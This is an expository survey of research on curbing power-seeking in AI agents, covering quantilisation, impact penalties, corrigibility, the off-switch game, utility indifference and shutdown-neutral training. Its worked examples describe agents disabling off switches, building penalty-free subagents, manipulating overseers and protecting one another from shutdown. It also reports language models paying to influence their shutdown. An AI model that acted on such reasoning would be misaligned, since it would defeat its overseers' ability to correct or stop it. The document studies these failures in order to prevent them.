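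Falling utility also complicates learning, because the value of the next reward depends on how much the agent has already collected. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, deal with this by giving the agent a running record of its past rewards, which they call its stock. They trained a single agent to achieve various specified scores in the video game Pong. This shows that agents can learn to aim for a target in at least one fairly complex game. It isn't evidence that such agents seek less power, since a player needs good control of the game to finish on a chosen score.

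An agent with several objectives can also satisfice, which means accepting a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that organisms generally do this, as Hamidi and Deacon (2025) note in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. Vamplew and colleagues describe learning agents that switch to another objective once the first reaches a threshold, or that gradually give the first less weight. Whether this inhibits power-seeking depends on which objective the agent turns to. An agent that has mined enough ore has less reason to buy another mine if it then turns to keeping its workers safe, but if it turns to maximising profit, the threshold has only delayed its power-seeking.

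Hamidi and Deacon suggest treating a drive as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. In one of their examples, an agent gathers food while keeping risk within a budget. Suppose each foraging trip carries a 10% risk of death and the budget allows an average risk of 5%. The best policy is to go out half the time. No single reward function makes this mixture better than both always going out and always staying in. The agent should always choose whichever option is worth more, and if the two are worth the same, it has no reason to prefer the mixture. A limit on power could also be a condition the agent must meet rather than another quantity to trade against the task, though the designer would still have to decide what to limit.

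A simple threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan an agent will choose. If buying a modest amount of steel and taking over the steel industry both produce enough paperclips, a satisficer may choose either. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers agents that pick at random among outcomes above a threshold, so even without an incentive to seek power, such an agent can end up with power if most of the acceptable outcomes involve it.

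### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Quantilisation addresses this by specifying where the acceptable plans come from. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for tasks where a utility function leaves out some of what people care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

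A quantiliser starts with a probability distribution over plans that the designer has reason to trust, such as one based on records of how people do the task. This is called the base distribution. The agent ranks the plans by its utility function, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to the plans in the distribution.

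Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the main property. A quantiliser chooses any plan at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If the base distribution leads to some outcome with probability $e$, the quantiliser leads to it with probability at most $e/q$. For a disaster with $e = 0.000001$ and a fraction of $q=0.01$,

$$\frac{e}{q} = \frac{0.000001}{0.01} = 0.0001,$$

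or 1 in 10,000. The worst case is that every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%. Discarding the other 99% then makes each of them 100 times as likely. The bound therefore holds even if the utility function rates disaster as the best possible result, and the designer doesn't need to know what the disaster would be.

Choosing $q$ means trading off performance against harms the scores miss. Suppose the base plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and overstate the plans' true value by at most 0.001 on average. Carey gives Taylor's guarantee that the average overstatement grows by at most a factor of $1/q$.

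| Fraction $q$ | Average score | Largest average overstatement | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.940 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | −0.0005 |

The guarantee is highest at a fraction of about 0.045. Optimising harder raises the score a little but allows much larger hidden losses. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee if the designer knows only the average overstatement under the base distribution.

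This result requires a limit on how far the utility function can underrate a plan. Carey shows that if it can underrate plans without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has the better guarantee. If it can also overrate plans without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

The base distribution matters even more. If it records the behaviour of people who often seek influence, the agent may seek influence more often than they do. And $e$ must actually be small, which is hard to check for an event that people expect once in a million tries.

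The bound also covers only one choice at a time, so the risk accumulates over many choices. If an agent makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If the agent drew the same number of choices from the base distribution, the chance would be about 1%.

The protection a quantiliser gives also depends on whether it ranks whole plans or individual steps. Suppose a takeover requires three consecutive steps, each with a base probability of 0.01, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. With $q=0.01$, a quantiliser that ranks whole plans carries out the takeover with probability at most 1 in 10,000. If it ranks each step separately with the same $q$, the bound for each step is $0.01/0.01 = 1$, and the agent could take all three with certainty. Carey therefore applies the definition to whole policies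 for tasks with many steps.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right, but its real task was to reach the finish quickly. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary learning agents got high scores in all three but did badly at the real task. The quantilisers did better than those agents, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at $q=0.01$. That fraction is about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations, and the paper's description of its methods mentions no fraction below 0.125, so this result needs to be replicated. In pinball, the only task that met the guarantee's conditions, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that the guarantee didn't strictly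 apply to the quantilisers tested, because they learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the intended distribution.

Forethought described training a quantiliser as an open problem in a reply to a reader of its newsletter. One rough substitute is to draw 100 plans from the base distribution and carry out the best. The chance that a disastrous plan is among them is at most $100e$, the same 1 in 10,000 as before. This is practical only if a reasonably good plan turns up in 100 draws.

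Taylor intended the method for limited optimisation, and its safety bound can fail on very hard tasks. Suppose only one plan in a billion from the base distribution would cure a disease. To have a good chance of picking such a plan, the agent would need a $q$ of around one in a billion. If a disaster had a base probability $e$ of one in a million, the bound $e/q$ would be about 1,000, which offers no protection because no probability can exceed 1.

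## Penalties for changes in power

A penalty on effort misses power that an agent can gain with little effort. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, instead penalises an action for changing what the agent would be able to achieve. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to limit the damage from badly specified rewards. Its example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function doesn't mention the equipment. The designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. Nobody can list every such accident in advance, but many of them change how well the robot could pursue other goals. Gaining power also changes how well it could pursue them, so the same penalty might restrain power-seeking.

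### The formula and a worked case

The designer supplies a task reward $R$ and a set of $n$ auxiliary goals, which are other reward functions. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but the penalty depends on how well it could. In state $s$, action $a$ earns

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing for one step. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

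The table applies this to three actions, with three auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.5.

| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Average change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Power grab | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary action | 2 | 5, 6, 5 | 0.33 | 1.83 |

Without the penalty, the agent would seize power. If the penalty's weight is between about 0.27 and 6, the agent chooses the ordinary action instead. Above 6, even the ordinary action scores below zero, so the agent does nothing.

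The penalty resembles a change in POWER, since both average over many goals, but the penalty takes the absolute value of each change before averaging. If one auxiliary value rose by 4 and another fell by 4, their average would stay the same, but the penalty would still measure a change of 4.

### The choice of baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that any penalty of this kind needs a baseline, a situation to compare with, and shows in small grid worlds how a poor baseline creates bad behaviour.

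The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. Agents that used this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the person ate it.

Another baseline is the world if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but fails when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of the belt. Without the agent, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. Agents penalized against this baseline collected their reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed.

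The formula above uses a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It penalises a change once, when the agent makes it, and it avoided both failures.

A one-time penalty, however, does less to deter a power grab whose gains last. Suppose the power grab in the worked case yields 3 at every later step with no further penalty. After two steps it has earned 4 in total, compared with 3.67 for taking the ordinary action twice. Over ten steps, repeating the ordinary action is never the best plan, whatever the penalty weight. The agent grabs power at any weight below 7.5 and does nothing at any weight above it. Longer-lasting power would normally raise the auxiliary values by more, since they also add up future rewards, but nothing guarantees that the penalty grows as much as the benefit.

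"Doing nothing" can also be a dangerous baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel means a crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. Steering incurs a large penalty, because it preserves the agent's ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal, which the crash would have destroyed. Following the road would be a better baseline here, but a designer would have to work out the right baseline for each job.

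### Effects that arrive later

Comparing actions over a single step can badly understate a delayed effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns a reward of 1 per step. Disabling the switch now changes the attainable value by only 1, because the comparison is with an agent that does nothing now and disables the switch at the next step. The full value of staying on, though, is $1/(1-0.996) = 250$ at their discount rate of 0.996.

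Their remedy is to imagine several more steps of doing nothing after each option and compare the results. The agent is then still on in one case and shut down in the other, so the penalty is large. This method requires a predictive model and misses anything that happens after the last imagined step. Krakovna and colleagues use a formula that covers all later steps, but their implementation works only in environments without randomness.

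### Losses, gains and the off switch

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, penalises only losses. It asks how easily the agent can get to each state. Let $\rho(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. With current state $s$, baseline state $s'$ and $N$ states in all, the penalty is

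$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\big(\rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y),\,0\big).$$

If 20 of 100 states require an intact vase, and the number of steps doesn't matter, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.2. The agent receives no penalty for gaining access to new states. This kind of penalty can protect vases, but it would not reduce the power grab's score of 3 in the worked case.

Penalising a fall in empowerment instead would also miss some damage. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could replace the sushi with a vase and have as much control as before, though over different things.

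AUP penalises gains in auxiliary value as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent expects to be switched off when it does nothing, hiding from its operators raises its auxiliary values, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. Penalising both also means the agent has no reason to switch itself off, since that would be a large change too.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in 2019 in five grid worlds. The agent had at most 20 steps to earn a task reward of 1, and the researchers deducted 2 from its hidden performance score for a particular side effect:

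- pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out
- bumping into a person
- disabling the off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. Most of the agents could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with the one-step baseline and lookahead | None |
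| AUP without lookahead | Off switch |
| AUP penalising only losses | Off switch |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

The off-switch test is the closest to power-seeking, and an agent can pass it only by accepting shutdown and giving up its reward. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent's world with one where it had never acted, they found the same difference between penalising losses and penalising all changes. Unlike the agent in the table, their agents also left the switch alone when the baseline was the starting state, probably because of the penalty weight. Krakovna's team tuned the weight separately for each environment using the hidden performance score, whereas Turner and colleagues report that their agent passes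 only at weights above 1. A designer who doesn't know the possible side effects in advance would not have this score to tune the weight with.

### A larger test in SafeLife

Random auxiliary goals worked in these small worlds, and five were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues explain that this works because an action that makes one goal much harder often makes many others harder too. But learning how well an agent could pursue a random goal is impractical in a world with billions of states.

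*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried a different kind of auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. It earned nothing for green patterns, and the side-effect score measured how far these ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

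The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its view of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain. It then trained on the task, usually for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of PPO agents trained on the task reward alone.

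| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

A cruder penalty, which applied to any difference from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in the second and fourth tasks, where little changed by itself. But when yellow cells appeared at random, agents with that penalty usually earned no reward.

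These results are good given so little information about what to protect, but the researchers scored the agents in their training environments. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of what happened in the grid worlds, and the researchers could only guess why. SafeLife is also weak evidence about power-seeking, because disturbing a green pattern gives the agent no power.

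### Setting the weight

The effect of a given weight depends on how the formula scales the penalty. The 2019 version divides the total change in the auxiliary values by their total when the agent does nothing. In the worked case, this makes the penalty for the power grab $0.5 \times 12/15 = 0.4$, so the agent grabs power after all, and the weight must exceed about 1.36 to stop it. A weight can also be too high. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.5 made the agents more cautious, but at higher weights they stopped moving. Similarly, *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty and no task reward reduced task success to zero in every run.

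Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is operating:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one action in ten does harm.

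The adaptive agent was compared with a fixed-weight AUP agent on a grid where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter. When both agents harmed animals on about 23% of steps, the adaptive one earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. The method was also tested on language models playing two text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, with a target of 10% for violations of ethical rules. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

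The text adventures kept the form of the penalty but replaced the attainable values with scores from five smaller models, which rated each action for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The agent was therefore penalized for actions whose scores differed from those of the safest option, not for gaining power. The method also learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and a successful takeover might leave nobody able to raise the weight.

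### Acting through a second agent

The penalty measures only what the agent itself could do. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines how an agent might exploit this by building a second agent that pursues the task without any penalty. The first agent can then do nothing forever and incur no penalty.

Building a helper should normally raise the first agent's auxiliary values, because the agent could then ask it for help. If the helper would do whatever it was told, the values might go from (5, 5, 5) to (9, 9, 9), and the agent would incur a penalty. But a powerful helper could limit its assistance so that the values stay at (5, 5, 5). In an *Appendix*, Armstrong adds that the helper can commit in advance to how it would respond to a request. The first agent never makes the request, but because it could, the commitment still changes the values used to calculate the penalty.

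One possible reply is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. If the agent builds a helper that does the task well, the agent's expected task reward rises, even if the helper refuses every request. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for building the helper, as long as the comparison extends far enough into the future. This closes the easiest loophole, but it also penalises an agent for finding a much better way to do its job. Armstrong's argument is theoretical, and no agent in the experiments above could build another agent.

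The formula also doesn't measure changes in anyone else's power, except where they affect the agent's own abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes taking other agents into account directly, an approach that a later section covers.

### Useful power and uncertain estimates

Many useful jobs require some power, such as materials for a builder or computing time for a research system, and AUP penalises these gains in the same way as dangerous ones. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every change can hinder improvements people want. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. If the power grab in the worked case earned 10 instead of 3, its score would be 8. But a badly specified reward can also be large, and then the penalty fails in the situation it was meant for. A satiable goal would help by limiting how much reward a power grab could add.

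Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works well in the worked case because the ordinary action appears at a weight of 6, long before the power grab becomes attractive. If there were no ordinary action, the power grab would appear first, just below a weight of 0.75, so the designer would have to check each new plan before letting the agent carry it out.

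The agent also has to estimate its attainable values, and errors in these estimates don't cancel out. If an action leaves the values unchanged at (5, 5, 5) but the agent estimates (6, 4, 5), the average absolute change is 0.67 instead of zero. Random errors thus push the agent towards doing nothing. But if the agent fails to foresee what a new resource would let it do, the penalty for acquiring that resource is too small.

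*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AUP penalty fourth of five objectives, above the task itself, and treats estimating it accurately as the main unsolved problem. It suggests estimating the penalty for a language model from distances between the model's internal representations, which takes little computation. It says this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but that agents working for hours with tools would need more training data. Even in a short chat, the internal representations of a harmless command and one that hands over control of a server could differ only slightly.

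In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

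## Designs that accept human override

A penalty on changes in power can stop an agent from disabling its off switch, but only if the designer chooses the right weight and baseline. Another approach is to choose goals or preferences that give the agent no reason to resist an override. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues named the property they wanted "corrigibility". As Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

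### Override as a cost to a settled goal

In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Clark gives a general reason for an agent to resist. The agent's goal takes time, and people may stop the agent or change its goal before it finishes. Let $X^*$ be what the agent would achieve if nobody intervened, $v$ the chance of an override, and $L$ the average loss from one. The agent can then expect to achieve

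$$X^* - vL.$$

If $X^*$ is 100, $v$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 50, this comes to 95. A lower $v$ would improve the result whatever the goal was about.

The argument applies only to an agent whose goal is settled, which Clark takes to mean that the agent sees no value in being corrected. Such an agent doesn't think an override could teach it anything about its goal, and it doesn't expect its overseers to catch its mistakes. Clark also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and must keep running to achieve its goal.

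Reducing $v$ has costs too, so the agent may still do better by complying. Suppose a campaign to influence its overseers costs 0.5 and has an even chance of halving $v$, which would recover 2.5. If the overseers discover the campaign, they intervene and the agent loses 60, instead of the 5 it would lose on average anyway. With a 2% chance of discovery, the campaign's net value is

$$0.5 \times 2.5 - 0.5 - 0.02 \times (60 - 5) = -0.35,$$

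and the agent complies. With a 1% chance the net value is 0.2, and the agent goes ahead. Clark doesn't estimate these quantities for any real system.

Clark's main result is about agents that value human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat such a goal, but manipulating the few people who can override the agent might hardly affect it. Suppose the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, and manipulation harms only the overseers. The harm then costs the goal at most the overseers' share of the population, $\rho$. If manipulation would gain the agent a fraction $N$ of its goal after all other costs, the harm can deter it only if

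$$\rho \ge N.$$

Clark guesses that roughly 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people hold the override, in AI laboratories and regulators, so $\rho$ is about 0.0000025. About 8.1 million people would have to share the override to deter manipulation that gains a thousandth of the goal.

That calculation assumes that the most the agent could achieve equals the welfare of the whole population. In a modest deployment the agent has much less to gain from manipulation, so the harm to overseers could be enough to deter it. The threshold also doesn't apply if the goal forbids manipulating anyone, or if losing control of the system makes the whole population worse off. $N$ may also be zero or negative, in which case manipulation isn't worthwhile. Clark has found a weakness in one way of writing a welfare goal, but the preprint gives no probability that an agent would exploit it.

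Clark also gave eight language models from different developers the premises without the preprint's vocabulary. In most of their attempts, six derived both the loss from override and the reason to reduce it. Current models can therefore follow the argument from its premises, but this is not evidence that they have settled goals.

### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent that isn't sure what people want has a reason to let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how good a certain action would be. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

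Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 15 = 0$, the same as switching off. A faultless human allows the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the human makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, waiting is worth

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 15 = 2.4.$$

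Waiting is still the best option, and the robot would pay up to 2.4 to keep its off switch working.

Waiting benefits the robot only because the human's choice gives it information about the action's value. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting at once yields 10, while waiting yields 7 because the human wrongly stops the robot 30% of the time. The table shows how the robot's best option depends on $p$, the probability it assigns to the action being worth 10 rather than −15.

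| How often the human errs | Robot switches itself off | Robot waits | Robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | $p$ between 0 and 1 | Never |
| 10% | $p$ below 0.14 | $p$ from 0.14 to 0.93 | $p$ above 0.93 |
| 30% | $p$ below 0.39 | $p$ from 0.39 to 0.78 | $p$ above 0.78 |
| 50% | $p$ below 0.60 | Never strictly better | $p$ above 0.60 |

If the human errs 50% of the time, their choice carries no information, so the robot has no reason to preserve its off switch.

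Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how fast the human's probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deference disappears when the robot has little doubt, or when the human's choices depend too weakly on the action's value. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that, if the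 human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

These results cover a single decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the human differently but also analyzes only one play of the game. A robot that works for months keeps learning, and as it becomes surer of what people want, $p$ moves out of the range where waiting is best. The robot may also be able to learn without the human. If it could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and act only if it was, it would get 6 instead of the 2.4 it gets by relying on the human who errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Making the robot permanently unsure is a poor remedy because a robot that underrates its own knowledge is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

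The robot's beliefs about the human matter more than the human's actual reliability. At $p = 0.9$, a robot that expects the human to err 30% of the time acts at once, even if the human never errs. Clark cites Carey as showing that an agent with mistaken beliefs about people can resist correction within this framework.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving a robot the goal of doing what is best for people as a difficult open problem, and proposes a construction that designers could apply to any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead ranks the agent's objectives, with safety above the task. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this kind of ranking provably meets criteria for corrigibility without relying on uncertainty about preferences.

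### Compensation for shutdown

Utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong that Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, pays the agent for what it loses by shutting down. The agent has a normal utility function $U_N$, which applies if nobody presses a shutdown button, and another function $U_S$, which rewards shutting down if somebody does. The designer adds a compensating term to the second:

$$U_S + \Big(\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]\Big).$$

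If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, the compensation is 9. With a probability $p$ that someone presses the button, the agent expects

$$(1-p) \times 10 + p \times (1 + 9) = 10$$

whatever $p$ is. It gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it.

An indifferent agent also gains nothing from having a working button. If repairing a broken button lowers its utility by 0.1, the agent expects 9.9 with the repair and 10 without it, so it leaves the button broken. If it can gain 0.1 by selling the button's wiring, it takes the button apart. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot with the fallible human would give up as much as 2.4 for the repair. An indifferent agent therefore tolerates shutdown but doesn't meet the requirement to repair safety measures. It also has no reason to make sure that any new agent it builds has a working button.

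The compensation can give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 in good conditions and 2 in bad conditions, and the two are equally likely. If nobody ever presses the button, the agent expects 6. If the agent instead arranges for someone to press the button whenever conditions are bad, the button stays unpressed only in good conditions. The expected value of $U_N$ given no press is then 10, and the compensation raises the value of shutdown to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 without having improved anything. A designer can remove this incentive by basing the compensation on what normal operation would have been worth in the actual conditions, which brings the expected value back to 6.

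### No preference about when to stop

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why both designs are so delicate. In Thorstad's restatement, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it doesn't object to tampering as such. Such an agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects from shutdown.

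Thorstad objects that nobody in this model asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent expects from continuing, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes would prefer to obey. He concludes that the theorem doesn't show that agents will resist shutdown when people warn them of a catastrophe. That is right, but the theorem still applies to an agent that prefers to stay on even after hearing the warning.

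Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, avoids the theorem with an agent that has "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can prefer one run to another of the same length, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths. Clark's argument doesn't apply to such an agent, because Clark assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

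Having no preference between two runs is different from valuing them equally. An agent that values them equally will choose whichever run gains an extra coin, while a POST agent will still have no preference.

Suppose a robot that collects coins will shut down after either two steps or five, with equal probability. It can pay 1 coin to raise the chance of the longer run to 90%.

| Choice | Two-step run | Five-step run | Average coins |
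|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 2 coins, 50% chance | 6 coins, 50% chance | 4.0 |
| Pay 1 coin | 1 coin, 10% chance | 5 coins, 90% chance | 4.6 |

A robot that maximises its average number of coins pays. A POST agent compares the choices one length at a time and doesn't pay, because not paying leaves it with more coins at each length (two instead of one, and six instead of five). POST alone doesn't guarantee this choice, but Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions together imply a property called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is.

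The agent might still change its shutdown time if it had to give up nothing to do so. Like an indifferent agent, it would also sell the wiring from its off switch if that earned it slightly more coins at both lengths. Thornley's proposal therefore protects against resistance only when the agent would have to give something up to resist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with a robot that learns what people want. It treats the shutdown instruction as a separate part of each choice and requires preferences about the task to be independent of preferences about shutdown.

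### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposed training such agents with "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories" (DReST). The agent plays a series of short games and can't tell which game in the series it is playing. Its reward for a game is lower if earlier games in the series had the same length.

In a simplified version, a perfectly played game earns 1, and the reward for any game is multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier game of the same length. An agent that always chooses the long run earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44$ over four perfect games. An agent that flips a coin to choose the length earns 3.71 on average. The reward therefore encourages the agent to choose the length at random and then play as well as possible at that length.

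The researchers measure both parts of this behaviour. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it peaks at 1 bit when the agent chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could expect to collect at the length it chose. In the 2024 experiments, simple agents in grid worlds learned to be both useful and neutral.

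*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents with deep neural networks and to language models. A post of the same name about the work reports that DReST agents trained with PPO scored 11% higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, and that those trained with A2C, another standard learning algorithm, scored 18% higher. The researchers also tested the language models Qwen and Llama in a setting outside their training, where a model could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened.

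| Measure | Qwen, without and with DReST | Llama, without and with DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 and 0.30 | 0.42 and 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 and 0.01 | 0.53 and 0.00 |

The rows differ because a language model gives each possible answer a probability. After DReST training, paying to influence shutdown was almost never the most likely answer. But if the models picked answers at random according to these probabilities, Qwen would still pay 30% of the time and Llama 23%. A fully neutral agent would never pay. It is encouraging that the training carried over to a new setting at all, but these rates are far too high for a safety mechanism. The test also gave the models a ready-made option to influence shutdown, and an agent on a long task might find ways to avoid shutdown that its training never covered.

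### The price in competence

Thorstad argues that an agent can have a high usefulness score and still perform much worse than an ordinary agent. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in two steps and two coins in five. An ordinary agent always extends the run and gets 2 coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, yet its usefulness score is perfect because it collects every coin available at each length. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and says it can be arbitrarily large. According to him, Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

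One answer is that people should decide how long an agent runs. If a job needs five steps, they can schedule five. That works for planned shutdowns, but accidents also end runs. The robot that refused to pay 1 coin for a better chance of a longer run would also refuse to pay it to reduce the risk of a flat battery or a collision with a truck. To avoid this, the designer would have to define run length by deliberate human shutdowns only, and the agent would have to learn to distinguish them from accidents.

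Whether designs that accept override are worth their drawbacks depends on how often agents would otherwise resist. Thorstad thinks existing arguments for catastrophic resistance need much more support. Researchers are still measuring how current systems respond to shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, adds such requests to recordings of agents at work. A later section covers these tests.

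### Agents that protect or build other agents

POST removes only preferences about the length of the agent's own run. Suppose the coin-collecting robot has a helper, which raises its total from 2 coins to 4 in a short run and from 6 to 9 in a long one. If someone is about to switch off the helper, the robot will pay 1 coin to prevent it, because it then ends up with 3 coins instead of 2 in a short run and 8 instead of 6 in a long one. A group of agents that are each neutral about their own shutdown could therefore still protect one another from being shut down.

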